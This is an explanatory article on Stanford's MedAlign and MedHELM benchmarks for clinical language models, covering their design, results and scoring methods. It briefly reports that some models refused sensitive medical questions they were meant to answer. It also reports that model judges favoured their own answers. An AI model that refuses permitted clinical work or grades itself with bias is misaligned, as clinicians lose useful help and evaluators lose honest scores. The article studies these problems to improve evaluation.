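# MedAlign and MedHELM: Nigam Shah's work on testing language models on clinical tasks

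## Why medical exam scores were not enough

MedAlign and MedHELM are benchmarks for testing large language models on medical work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and can then answer questions, summarize documents or draft letters. MedAlign, which a Stanford University group released in 2023, scores answers to clinicians' own requests about real patient records. MedHELM followed in 2025 and consists of 37 benchmarks covering clinical, research and administrative tasks. Both were meant as an alternative to scores on medical exam questions, which were the main evidence in the field at the time.

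Nigam Shah had a senior role in both projects, but others did much of the work. Shah is a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford and, according to Stanford Medicine, chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. *MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano et al., 2023) lists five equal first contributors and names Shah, Emma Brunskill and Jason Fries as joint leaders. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui, Fuentes et al., 2026) credits Suhana Bedi, Hejie Cui, Miguel Fuentes and Alyssa Unell with conceiving the study, designing the experiments and leading the project. Shah, the last-named author, contributed to the original idea, the methods and the datasets. Other members of the MedHELM team came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Microsoft. The computer scientist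 Percy Liang and Stanford Health Care's chief information officer, Michael Pfeffer, are coauthors of both papers.

In the MedHELM paper, Shah declares several outside interests. He cofounded Prealize Health, a predictive analytics company, and Atropos Health, which produces medical evidence on demand. He sits on the board of the Coalition for Health AI and advises Opala, Curai Health and two drug makers. According to the declaration, none of these organizations took part in the work, and none makes a model that the paper compares. Microsoft has a more direct connection to the comparison. It employs several of the authors and sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and three of the nine models compared are OpenAI's. The authors disclose the employment. Outsiders can check a good part of the ranking themselves because they can obtain 23 of the 37 datasets, some only after approval.

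### An exam question and a clinician's request

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital medical history. It combines coded data, such as diagnoses, laboratory values and medication lists, with free-text notes, and each entry is dated. A patient with a long illness may have years of entries from many departments.

An exam question about asthma might describe a 24-year-old woman who wheezes three times a week, wakes at night with a cough and owns only a rescue inhaler, and then offer five treatments, one of which is best. Somebody has already examined this patient, decided which facts matter and put them into a paragraph. A clinician who contributed to MedAlign instead asked for a summary of a patient's asthma care plan, with the relevant tests, past exacerbations and treatments. The request contains none of these facts, which may be scattered across a lung function test from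 four years ago, an emergency department note and a letter in which an allergist explains why the patient stopped a drug. Some of the notes may contradict each other.

Scoring also differs. Researchers score a model's output against a reference answer. For the exam question, this is a single letter, so a computer can check the match. A clinician has to read the record and write the reference answer for the care plan, and two good summaries may have few words in common.

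Exam scores also don't measure how well a model works when a patient's record exceeds its context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. Exam questions never come near that limit. In the MedAlign experiments, the longest context was 32,768 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 25,000 English words, and most of the records were longer than that.

Clinicians also spend much of their time working with records. Fleming and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians spend 49% of their day on computers and ten hours a week writing documentation, and that reviewing one record to answer a question about the patient can take more than half an hour. They wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether models that did well on exam-style questions would also do well at this kind of work.

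### Shah's argument

Shah's case against exam scores began with a survey of models. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), with Shah as senior author, reviewed more than 80 language models for medicine, looking at what data their developers had used and what the models had learned to predict. One family of models produces text, having learned to predict the next word in clinical notes or research abstracts. The other works on the sequence of medical codes in a patient's record, and learns to predict the next day's codes or the time until a particular code appears, such as a stroke after a diagnosis of hypertension. These models output a list of numbers that represents the patient, which analysts can use to build a predictor of, say, readmission within 30 days, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. This second family was still immature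 in January 2026, when Shah and his coauthors wrote in a commentary that it was about where ChatGPT's predecessors stood between GPT-2 and GPT-3 (reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Healthcare hasn't reached its 'MedGPT moment'*).

In *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a 2023 JAMA article, Shah, David Entwistle (the chief executive of Stanford Health Care) and Pfeffer observed that clinicians had started to use general-purpose chatbots that were neither trained on medical records nor tuned on medical instructions. In their view, this meant technology companies were deciding what was right for medicine. They thought the medical profession had made the same mistake before, when it left the design of most hospital software to others. They wanted the profession to ask whether a model's training suits its intended use and whether anyone has verified the benefits its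 sellers promise.

They proposed that the profession build shared training collections of instructions with valid answers. One example of an instruction was a request to summarize a patient's past specialist visits. The MedAlign paper, dated three weeks after the article went online, describes a similar collection.

They used driving as an analogy for verification. A person who wants a license takes a multiple-choice knowledge test, the car goes through safety tests during manufacture, and then the person takes a road test in the car. Nobody gives the car the multiple-choice test, yet people do the equivalent when they call a language model fit to give medical advice because it passed the US licensing exam. They also raised two more technical concerns. Exam questions may have been in the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. And the usual evaluations leave out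 the clinician, although the point is to find out what a clinician and a model can do together.

An exam is informative about medical graduates because people who can answer its questions have usually also spent years with patients, so they tend to have both knowledge and practical skill. The analogy depends on this point, which the article leaves mostly implicit. A model can have the knowledge without the skill, and the size of that gap has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the analogy.

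Shah told Stanford Medicine that the prevailing way of testing language models was "LLM bingo", in which people tick off the tasks a model can do (pass the exam, summarize a history) without asking how well it does them, whether patients are better off, or whether it saves time or money.

The third text, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in 2025 and examined how researchers were evaluating language models in health care. Bedi later co-led MedHELM, and Shah was again the senior author. The review covers 519 studies from 2022 to 2024, which the team sorted by the data they used, the task they tested and the quality they measured. Only 5% of the studies, or about 26, used data from real patient care. According to a summary by OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers clinicians' medical questions, almost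 45% of the studies tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Few tested administrative work such as assigning billing codes. Most measured accuracy, with little assessment of bias or of how a tool would perform in deployment.

These figures show what researchers had been doing, not whether exam scores mislead. Testing that would require running the same models on exams and on realistic tasks and comparing the results, and the review established that almost nobody had been in a position to do so. More recently, Stanford Medicine (2026), introducing a report on the state of clinical AI by a network of researchers from Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, found that many claims of "superhuman" performance still rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations.

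### What an exam score is worth

Medical exams have several advantages as tests of language models. The questions already exist and a computer can mark them in minutes, whereas the MedAlign team needed hours of clinicians' time for its answers. Exams contain no patient data, so anyone can run them without a secure computing environment. Each question has one agreed answer, so researchers don't have to argue about the grader's judgment. Scores can be compared between models, between years and, roughly, with those of human candidates. The knowledge also matters in practice, since a model that confuses two drugs on an exam is unlikely to be safe with a patient's medication list. The MedHELM team evidently agrees, because its 37 benchmarks include several sets of exam questions.

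Models now score so close to the maximum on medical exams that they are hard to rank. Bedi, Cui and colleagues put the best results on MedQA, a standard set of licensing exam questions, at about 99%. If a test has 1,000 questions, a model with 99% accuracy misses ten. The margin of error on its score is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 98.6% may be just as good. When models miss so few questions, a few wrong or disputed entries in the answer key can decide their order. The scores are also less reliable because the questions may have leaked into training data. The risk of leaks is one reason the MedHELM team keeps 14 of its datasets private.

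OpenEvidence has since announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative or concluded that the tool had a weakness if the result had been bad. The second conclusion seems better, so a low score is still a useful warning. A high score removes that worry, but many models have one, so it doesn't help a hospital choose among them.

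### HELM, the general framework

A different kind of test needs shared rules, or hospitals and companies will report results that nobody can compare. MedHELM takes its rules from HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which CRFM developed in 2022 for language models in general. In *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), a post for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Shah, Pfeffer and Liang list HELM's principles as broad coverage, measurement with several metrics, and standardization. Broad coverage means testing models on many scenarios, and CRFM has now run dozens of models on hundreds of them. Standardization means that every model gets the same prompt for the same task. Otherwise, a company may adjust the wording of a question until its own model does well, and the gap to a competitor then reflects the wording. CRFM publishes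 the results on a public leaderboard and keeps updating them.

To turn a dataset into a benchmark under HELM, researchers specify a context, a prompt, a reference answer and a metric. The post illustrates this with a calculation. The context is a note about a 70-year-old man with badly controlled blood pressure, unstable results on a clotting test and an earlier bleed that required a transfusion. The prompt asks for his HAS-BLED score, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. He gets one point for each of those three problems and one for his age, so the reference answer is 4, and the metric is exact match. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, answered 3. Here, too, somebody has gathered the facts into one paragraph, because HELM sets only the form of a test, and its realism depends on the data people choose.

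HELM tests every model with the same prompt wording, which is fair to all of them but may underrate what a particular model could do after some adjustment. In the first MedHELM runs, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 often lost points because they declined to answer sensitive medical questions or wrote an explanation where the prompt called for a single choice. A hospital could probably fix some of this with a better prompt.

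### What Shah wants evaluation to do

In the same February 2025 post, Shah, Pfeffer and Liang repeated the comparison with a written test on traffic rules and said MedHELM was meant to make deployment safer and more reliable on tasks that matter in medicine. Later that year, JAMA published a report that drew on an earlier summit of more than sixty experts, including Shah. The report called for stronger oversight so that medical AI tools are tested, transparent and equitable (Handler, 2025). In an October 2026 article for Stanford HAI, Shah and his Stanford colleague Jonathan Chen looked back on three years of building "progressively harder, more realistic benchmarks".

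Even a realistic benchmark falls short of the standard Shah and colleagues set in their 2023 article. They wanted claims that a hospital used a model for a defined task in a specific workflow, measured something, and saw an outcome it had named in advance get better or worse. MedAlign and MedHELM supply the defined task and the measurement, but they run on stored data, and no clinician acts on the answers. Bedi, Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limit by leaving the study of models working alongside human experts to later research.

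## How MedAlign turns clinicians' requests into a test

Each item in MedAlign needs a clinician's request, the record of a patient the request applies to, and a reference answer. Some earlier researchers had shown clinicians a particular patient's record and asked what they would want to know. This yields relevant questions, but few people can take part because hospitals restrict access to patient data. Another team had a computer fill in question templates, which produced more than 73,000 questions but reduced their quality and variety. Fleming and colleagues collected the requests without showing anyone a record, then looked for suitable patients.

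### Collecting requests and finding patients

The team recruited clinicians at Stanford's medical center by email and sent them an online form. The form asked them to imagine a typical situation in their daily practice and write an instruction for a hypothetical AI assistant that helps with EHR tasks. The clinicians also noted which parts of the record they would consult, when they would make the request (before deciding whether to use contrast in a CT scan, for example), and whether the instruction applied to patients generally or only to those with certain conditions. The form contained no patient data, so they could fill it in outside a secure environment.

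Fifteen clinicians submitted 1,314 requests. One of them wrote 278 and another wrote only one. After the team removed near-duplicates, 983 requests were left. Only the 407 that applied to patients generally went on to the next stage.

To match each request to a patient, the team drew 77,200 people at random from the hospital's database and searched their records with BM25, a standard keyword method. BM25 scores documents higher the more of the search words they contain, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for document length. The search words came from the request and from the clinician's notes about the intended patient and situation. For each request, the team took the five highest-scoring records and read them in order until they found one that fit the request. The top record was relevant for 240 requests (59%), and at least one of the five was relevant for 303 (74%). The team discarded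 the other 104 requests.

A record drawn at random was relevant 38% of the time. Fleming and colleagues describe their method as about twice as good as random pairing, but they compare five records chosen by BM25 with one chosen at random. The like-for-like figures are 59% for BM25 and 38% for random pairing. Five random records might have done as well as BM25's five. If every request had a 38% chance of fitting any given record, at least one of five random records would fit in 91% of cases. The true figure would be lower, because some requests suit almost every patient and others almost none. Still, the keyword search may have contributed less than the paper suggests.

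Separating the two steps let the team gather many requests quickly, but it also tilted the test toward generic requests, because the 576 that concerned patients with particular conditions never received an answer. It also left in some requests that refer to material no single record contains. In one, a radiologist asks for a list of a resident's chest X-ray reports to be sorted by urgency, but the models received one patient's record and no list, and all of them failed.

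### Writing the reference answers

For each of the 303 pairs, a clinician other than the submitter, from the same specialty where possible, read the record and wrote the reference answer. They answered as if someone had asked on the last date in the record. The team wanted brief answers, and half of them are no longer than 43 tokens. Most of the work was finding the information. The 276 records contain 37,264 notes, and the median record is about 64,000 tokens long, while the longest is 496,000.

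One request was "Has she ever been on a statin before?" (statins lower cholesterol). Three clinicians answered it from the same record. One listed four statins and the problems each had caused. Another named two and explained why the patient had stopped them, and the third named the same two without an explanation. The answers differ a good deal in detail, but all three are correct, and the team accepted them as reference answers.

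### The 2023 experiment

Fleming and colleagues tested four language models in six set-ups. Vicuña-13B, Vicuña-7B and MPT-7B-Instruct were small models that anyone could download, with a context length of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Every MedAlign record is longer than that, so the team gave these models only the most recent part of each record. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, could take in 32,768 tokens, enough for about a fifth of the records. The team ran it with the most recent 32,768 tokens, and again with 2,048 to compare it fairly with the small models.

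In another setup, GPT-4 read the whole record in chunks. It wrote an answer from the oldest 30,000 tokens, then was told to update the answer if necessary after each later chunk.

Nine clinicians graded the responses with access to the full record. They didn't know which model wrote each response, and the order changed with every request. They marked a response as incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate given the record, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or didn't address the request. They also ranked the six responses by quality, with ties allowed.

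The table gives Fleming and colleagues' results. A set-up's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other set-ups that it won. The last column leaves out 44 requests that triggered a content filter.

| Set-up | Context length (tokens) | Correct, all 303 | Win rate | Mean rank (1 is best) | Correct, 259 unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole record in chunks | 32,768 at a time | 65.0% | 0.658 | 2.80 | 68.3% |
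| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 60.1% | 0.676 | 2.75 | 69.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 51.8% | 0.598 | 3.11 | 52.5% |
| Vicuña-13B | 2,048 | 35.0% | 0.401 | 3.92 | 35.9% |
| Vicuña-7B | 2,048 | 33.3% | 0.398 | 3.93 | 34.4% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | 31.7% | 0.269 | 4.49 | 30.5% |

The 35% error rate in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4 when it processed its input in chunks. When GPT-4 instead used a single context of 32,768 tokens, its error rate was 39.9%, but its win rate was higher.

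The content filter accounts for the difference in correctness. The team used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which blocks text that its classifiers flag as sexual, violent or otherwise harmful. A sentence in a medical note about a baby's difficulty with breastfeeding was enough to trigger the filter. It blocked at least one of the GPT-4 set-ups on 44 requests, and the team counted every error message as an incorrect response. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4 with a single long context got only one of these 44 right, while the chunked version got 20, because it could keep an answer from chunks that had passed the filter. On the other 259 requests, the single context was slightly ahead. Its score of 60.1% on all requests is the relevant figure for a hospital that buys GPT-4 with the same filter, because a blocked response is no use to a clinician, but its 69.9% on the 259 is a better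 measure of the model itself.

Chance also affects the scores, because the test has only 303 requests. A score of 65% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 303), so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. The three small models are only ten correct responses apart, so the test can't reliably rank them. GPT-4's lead over them is much too large to be chance, even when all four had 2,048 tokens.

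Cutting GPT-4's context from 32,768 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of correct responses from 182 to 157, or 8.3 percentage points. That is barely more than chance might produce between two separate samples of this size. But the filter hid much of the loss, because longer text is more likely to contain a phrase that triggers it. Excluding the 44 requests, the loss is 17 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

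GPT-4 answered half the requests correctly when given only 1,500 words of a record that might run to hundreds of pages. Some requests concern only the latest visit, and others hardly need the record, such as a request for a message telling colleagues about a new tracer for PET scans. Longer records were not consistently harder either. With a context window of 32,768 tokens, GPT-4 was right 61.6% of the time on the longest quarter of the records and 60.8% on the shortest quarter.

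A hospital can't use these scores to judge how well a current model would do. All four models date from 2023, and several models sold today accept a million tokens, about twice the length of the longest MedAlign record.

### What the requests cover

GPT-4's 65% is mainly a score for finding and summarizing information. Of the 303 answered requests, 223 are of this kind, 22 concern care planning, 13 are for a calculation or risk score, and 41 fall under "other". Only four are for help with a diagnosis, too few to show much about how well a model does at it. Given the records in chunks, GPT-4 got three of the four right, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

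Clinicians submitted 983 requests, of which 68% were for retrieving information and 17% were for care planning and diagnosis, the usual subjects of licensing exam questions. Fleming and colleagues take this as evidence that exam benchmarks miss most of what clinicians want. The result supports Shah's argument, but the form asked for instructions to an assistant for EHR tasks, and that wording probably encouraged requests to look things up. A more open question might have drawn more requests for help with diagnosis.

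All six set-ups failed at two simple lookups, the patient's last creatinine value (a measure of kidney function) and the date of the last chest CT, but all gave an acceptable response to a request for a high-level summary of the record. Fewer responses are acceptable when a request is precise, so the overall score depends partly on how clinicians phrased their requests.

Clinicians in internal medicine, radiology and neurology submitted 92% of the requests. Surgeons sent 12 and primary care clinicians sent three. The average share of correct responses ranged from 39% for cardiologists' requests to 83% for primary care requests, but the 83% is based on at most three requests.

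All the requests and records came from one medical center, where about 16% of patients are Asian and 5% are Black, compared with 6% and 14% nationally. The team compared performance across groups of patients and described the differences by race as minimal. But GPT-4, given the records in chunks, was correct for 87.4% of requests about Asian patients and 57.3% of those about White patients, a gap that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The requests also differed from patient to patient, which may explain the gap.

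### Automatic scores in place of clinicians

Clinicians can't grade every new model by hand, so the team tested whether a computer could rank the responses as the clinicians had. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings agreed. Tau is the number of pairs of responses that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. For example, six responses form 15 pairs, so if two clinicians agree on the order of 11 pairs and disagree on the other four, tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. The clinicians' average was slightly lower, at 0.44, so they often disagreed about which response was better.

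ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that a response and the reference answer share in the same order, reached 0.27. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, so that a synonym can count as a near match, reached 0.34. COMET, a language model that other researchers had developed to grade translations, had the best result, 0.37. It received passages from the patient's record as well as the reference answer.

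The statin question shows why shared words are a poor measure of whether an answer is right. One clinician wrote "Yes, this patient has been on pravastatin and simvastatin before." Another named the same two drugs and added that the patient had stopped because of muscle pain and because they didn't work. Of the 21 different words in the two answers, five (24%) appear in both. MPT-7B-Instruct responded "No, she has never been on a statin before", which is false. Of the 15 different words in that response and the first clinician's answer, four (27%) appear in both, so scoring answers by this percentage would rate the model's answer above the second clinician's.

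The clinicians' 0.44 is a low and uncertain standard for judging COMET's 0.37, even though the two figures look close. It comes from only 50 requests graded by three people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.53. COMET did separate the model families, ranking GPT-4 above Vicuña and Vicuña above MPT, but it was unreliable for close variants. On the full set, it gave GPT-4 a win rate of 0.60 with both 32,768 and 2,048 tokens of context, whereas the clinicians clearly preferred the longer context. When the team added three more models, COMET ranked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B above every version of GPT-4. GPT-4 with 32,768 tokens returned to the top once the blocked requests were removed, so the error messages had partly caused its lower ranking.

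Fleming and colleagues also used COMET and BERTScore to compare the ordinary chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with versions that other teams had tuned on medical instructions. Most of the medical versions scored lower. The researchers suggest that medical tuning concentrates on short, exam-like questions and makes models worse at working with long records. These scores alone are weak evidence, because COMET is least reliable at distinguishing close variants of a model.

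In later experiments for *TIMER* (2025), tuning a newer Llama model with a long context on short medical questions also lowered its MedAlign score. MedLM-Large, the best existing medical model in that comparison, answered only 41.3% of requests correctly. Models improved when they were tuned on instructions that depended on the timing of events in a record, so the effect of tuning seems to depend on the kind of medical text used.

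### Access and later use

Shah's group released MedAlign in February 2025 with two other sets of patient records. According to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), researchers anywhere can use them free for non-commercial purposes. They apply through the Redivis data portal, sign a data use agreement and show that they have completed training in research ethics and privacy. The released version of MedAlign contains 275 patients and 46,252 notes, compared with 276 and 37,264 in the paper. The 983 requests and 303 reference answers are unchanged. The main results also stayed the same when Fleming and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2024.

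MedAlign is for testing only. Fleming and colleagues forbid users to train or fine-tune a model on it, share the data, or send it to a commercial model service that doesn't comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The ban on training helps keep the test out of models' training data, where researchers suspect exam questions have ended up. The privacy rule makes outside checks harder, because a team without HIPAA-compliant access to a commercial model can test only models it runs itself. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which introduces an open alternative, classes MedAlign as one of two existing benchmarks with real patient histories over time and lists neither as open.

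Researchers have also used MedAlign to study narrower questions. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models overlook facts because of their position in a long record, which matters more now that whole records fit into a model's context. The researchers located the reference answer in the record for 270 patient-question pairs and compared six models' accuracy on older and more recent facts. But they scored free-text answers by the share of words in common with the reference answer, the same measure that rated the false statin answer above a true one, so clinicians would need to confirm any pattern they found.

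*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) used the clinicians' verdicts from 2023 as test material. A model receives a request, evidence from the chart and one of the old responses, and has to predict whether the clinician marked that response correct. The study used up to 200 such examples, the same ones for every model and prompt wording. MedHELM also includes 149 items from MedAlign.

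## How MedHELM selects tasks and scores answers

MedAlign's content depended on what fifteen clinicians happened to request. For MedHELM, the researchers first listed the kinds of work done in a health system, then looked for data to test each kind. The resulting benchmark is far too large for clinicians to grade by hand, so computers do all the scoring. The team uses three language models to judge free-text answers.

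### The list of tasks

The list, which the team calls a taxonomy, divides medical work into categories, subcategories and tasks. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, the researchers drafted it by reorganizing the tasks they had found in the JAMA review, with a clinician's help. The draft had 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories.

The team then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians sorted the subcategories into the five categories, and 96.7% of their choices matched the team's. They also rated how much of routine medical work the list covered, giving it an average of 4.21 out of 5. The team used their 107 comments to expand the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

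The sorting result is weak evidence because many of the task names reveal their category. "Documenting patient visits", for example, clearly belongs under clinical note generation. The result shows that the labels are clear, but the survey didn't measure how often each task comes up or how much time it takes. The coverage rating is more informative, although it applies to the draft, and 26 of the 29 respondents worked at Stanford. All 29 were physicians, so no scheduling or billing staff assessed the administrative tasks.

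| Category | Example of a task | Example of a benchmark | Subcategories | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Check for drug interactions | MedCalc-Bench: calculate a medical value from a patient note | 4 | 12 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a discharge summary | ACI-Bench: turn a conversation with a patient into a note | 4 | 6 |
| Patient communication and education | Draft a reply to a patient's message | MedicationQA: answer a consumer's question about a drug | 5 | 8 |
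| Medical research assistance | Match patients to a clinical trial | EHRSQL: write a database query for a research question | 5 | 6 |
| Administration and workflow | Schedule appointments | MIMIC-IV Billing Code: assign billing codes to a hospital stay | 4 | 5 |

Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, which the team calls full coverage, but 15 have only one, and most of the 121 tasks have none of their own. Some benchmarks are also a poor match for their subcategory. "Scheduling resources and staff" covers five tasks, including scheduling staff and managing inventory, but its only benchmark tests whether a model can identify patients eligible for hospice care. A hospital can't use that score to judge how well a model schedules staff. "Recording research processes" includes help with grant applications and study protocols, but its only benchmark tests whether a model can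 tell if a patient's notes show a further bone marrow transplant.

"Providing clinical knowledge support", by contrast, has seven benchmarks, four of which consist of exam questions. Two of those four, MedQA and MedMCQA, are the only benchmarks added since the May 2025 preprint, which had 35.

### Where the data come from

Nineteen of the 37 benchmarks already existed. The team made another five by adding a prompt and a scoring rule to collections of medical text that nobody had used to evaluate models. The remaining 13 are new, and 12 of those use EHR data. MedHELM caps most of the large datasets at 1,000 items. The smallest dataset has 67 counseling conversations from India.

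Anyone can download 16 of the datasets. Seven are gated, so researchers must apply for access, and 14 are private. Most of the private data come from Stanford Health Care, but one set consists of care plans written by health workers in Nigeria.

Developers can't train a model on private questions they have never seen, so a high score on those questions is unlikely to come from memorization. A model that does well on public benchmarks but badly on comparable private ones may have memorized the public ones. Private data also let the team use real records for tasks such as referral decisions, for which no benchmark existed.

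Outsiders can submit a model, which the team runs on the private data before posting the scores, but they can't check the questions or reference answers for mistakes. Mistakes are a real possibility. For example, some of the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, one of the public sets, were derived with the help of a language model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited those answers and developed a way for physicians to reassess them. No outside group can do the same for the private sets, which affects Administration most because four of its five benchmarks are private and the fifth is gated.

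In ClinicReferral, a private benchmark, a model has to decide whether a patient meets the criteria for referral to the Sequoia Clinic, but the version of the prompt printed in the paper doesn't state the criteria. A reviewer might want to check whether the notes contain them, because otherwise the model has to guess.

### From a conversation to a score

An item from ACI-Bench illustrates the parts of a benchmark. The context is the transcript of a visit by a patient named Andrew. The prompt is an instruction to summarize the conversation as a clinical note with four sections: history of present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan. The reference answer is a note that a clinician wrote from the conversation. It describes Andrew as a 59-year-old with depression, type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure who has come in with an upper respiratory infection. The metric is the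 jury's score, because many notes could be right.

In some tasks, the prompt doesn't fit the reference answer well. MTSamples Procedures is meant to test how well a model documents an operation. Its prompt asks for "a reasonable treatment plan", but the reference answer is an account of the surgery, so a model that follows the instruction may lose points.

Thirteen of the 37 benchmarks are open-ended. The other 24 have answers that a computer can check directly (the paper's figure of 22 is apparently left over from the preprint). Most use exact match. MedCalc-Bench accepts a range of values for continuous quantities, and for EHRSQL the computer runs the model's query and checks the result. In Medec, the model reads a note that may contain an error and must correct any faulty sentence. The score depends only on whether the model detects that the note has an error, so a model that changes the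 wrong sentence still gets credit.

Billing codes need a different rule because one hospital stay can have several. MedHELM uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the model found). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the right codes are J44.1 for a flare-up of chronic lung disease and I10 for high blood pressure. A model that lists both codes plus a wrong one has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.80. A model that lists only J44.1 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. MedHELM pools the codes from all the notes before it calculates the score.

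### The LLM-jury

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judge the free-text answers. For an ACI-Bench item, each judge receives the conversation, the model's note and a reference note to consult when needed. It rates the model's note from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and gives a short reason for each rating. The score is the mean of the nine ratings.

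Suppose GPT-4o gives a note 4 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 5 for clarity, Claude gives it 3, 2 and 5, and Llama gives it 4, 4 and 5. The nine ratings add up to 35, so the score is 35/9, or 3.89.

A simple mean gives a point for clarity the same weight as a point for accuracy. If all three judges gave another note 2 for accuracy but 5 for completeness and clarity, it would score 4.0 and beat the first note despite its errors. Almost all the answers in MedHELM's results were clear, so clarity ratings did little to distinguish them. The judges' average ratings ranged from 4.74 to 4.97 for clarity, 3.91 to 4.36 for accuracy, and 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness. Completeness ratings also varied most from answer to answer, so omissions may affect an answer's score more than errors do.

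The team also checked how faulty reference answers affect the jury's scores. Some reference summaries of radiology reports, for example, contained facts from the patient's record that the models were not given. The researchers had GPT-4o mini flag such cases in the five reformulated benchmarks. It flagged fewer than 5% of the answers in three of them and more in the other two, but the jury's scores were similar for flagged and unflagged items. The team concludes that the jury can cope with imperfect references. The result could also mean that the judges rely mostly on their own medical knowledge, which would be a weakness on questions where that knowledge is wrong.

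### Judges that are also contestants

All three judges were among the nine models the study compared, so each rated its own answers. A model may rate its own output higher than others would, a tendency known as self-preference. The team chose judges from three companies to limit this kind of bias, and tested whether the rankings changed when different models served on the jury.

The paper says the test covered all seven possible three-judge combinations from a pool of models, but no pool gives exactly seven (four models give four combinations, and five give ten). The paper reports ratings from only three judges, who can form seven juries of one, two or three members, so the team probably compared those seven. If so, every jury consisted entirely of models that were also being evaluated.

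The rankings were fairly stable. The team compared them using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation was above 0.85 on 11 of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, with a low of 0.54 on NoteExtract. The top two models stayed the same on 12 benchmarks, and so did the bottom two.

These results make it unlikely that one judge decides the whole ranking, but they don't rule out self-preference. If one of nine models moves up three places and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.90. The juries also overlap, which pushes the correlations up, and a bias that all three judges share wouldn't show. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would compare each judge's ratings of its own answers with the other two judges' ratings of the same answers. Self-preference can't explain the top of the overall table, because neither of the two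 leading models was a judge, although one of them, o3-mini, comes from the same company as GPT-4o, which was.

More recent research gives reason for concern about using models as judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence's tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 markedly preferred its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on all five criteria.

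Combining the judges into a jury didn't solve the problem. The average Kendall's tau between the jury's rankings and the physicians' was −0.07, or no agreement beyond chance. This average covers only four systems, which form six pairs on each criterion and 30 pairs in all. The jury and the physicians put about 14 of those pairs in the same order and 16 in the opposite order, so a few close pairs could change the result a good deal. The judges also had no reference answers, which MedHELM's judges usually have.

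*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), however, found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on the four tasks where it was tested. The judges in that study scored answers against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, which may leave less room for a preference about style. MedHELM's judges use broader criteria that are the same for every item in a benchmark, so neither study settles how large self-preference is in MedHELM.

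### The comparison with clinicians

To validate the jury, the team had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians rating each answer. The answers were 31 notes from ACI-Bench and 25 replies to patients' questions from MEDIQA. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, with 95% intervals in parentheses. BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which the MedAlign team also tried, automatically measure an answer's similarity to the reference answer.

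| Agreement (ICC) | Both, 56 answers | ACI-Bench, 31 answers | MEDIQA, 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury with clinicians | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| BERTScore with clinicians | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
| ROUGE-L with clinicians | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

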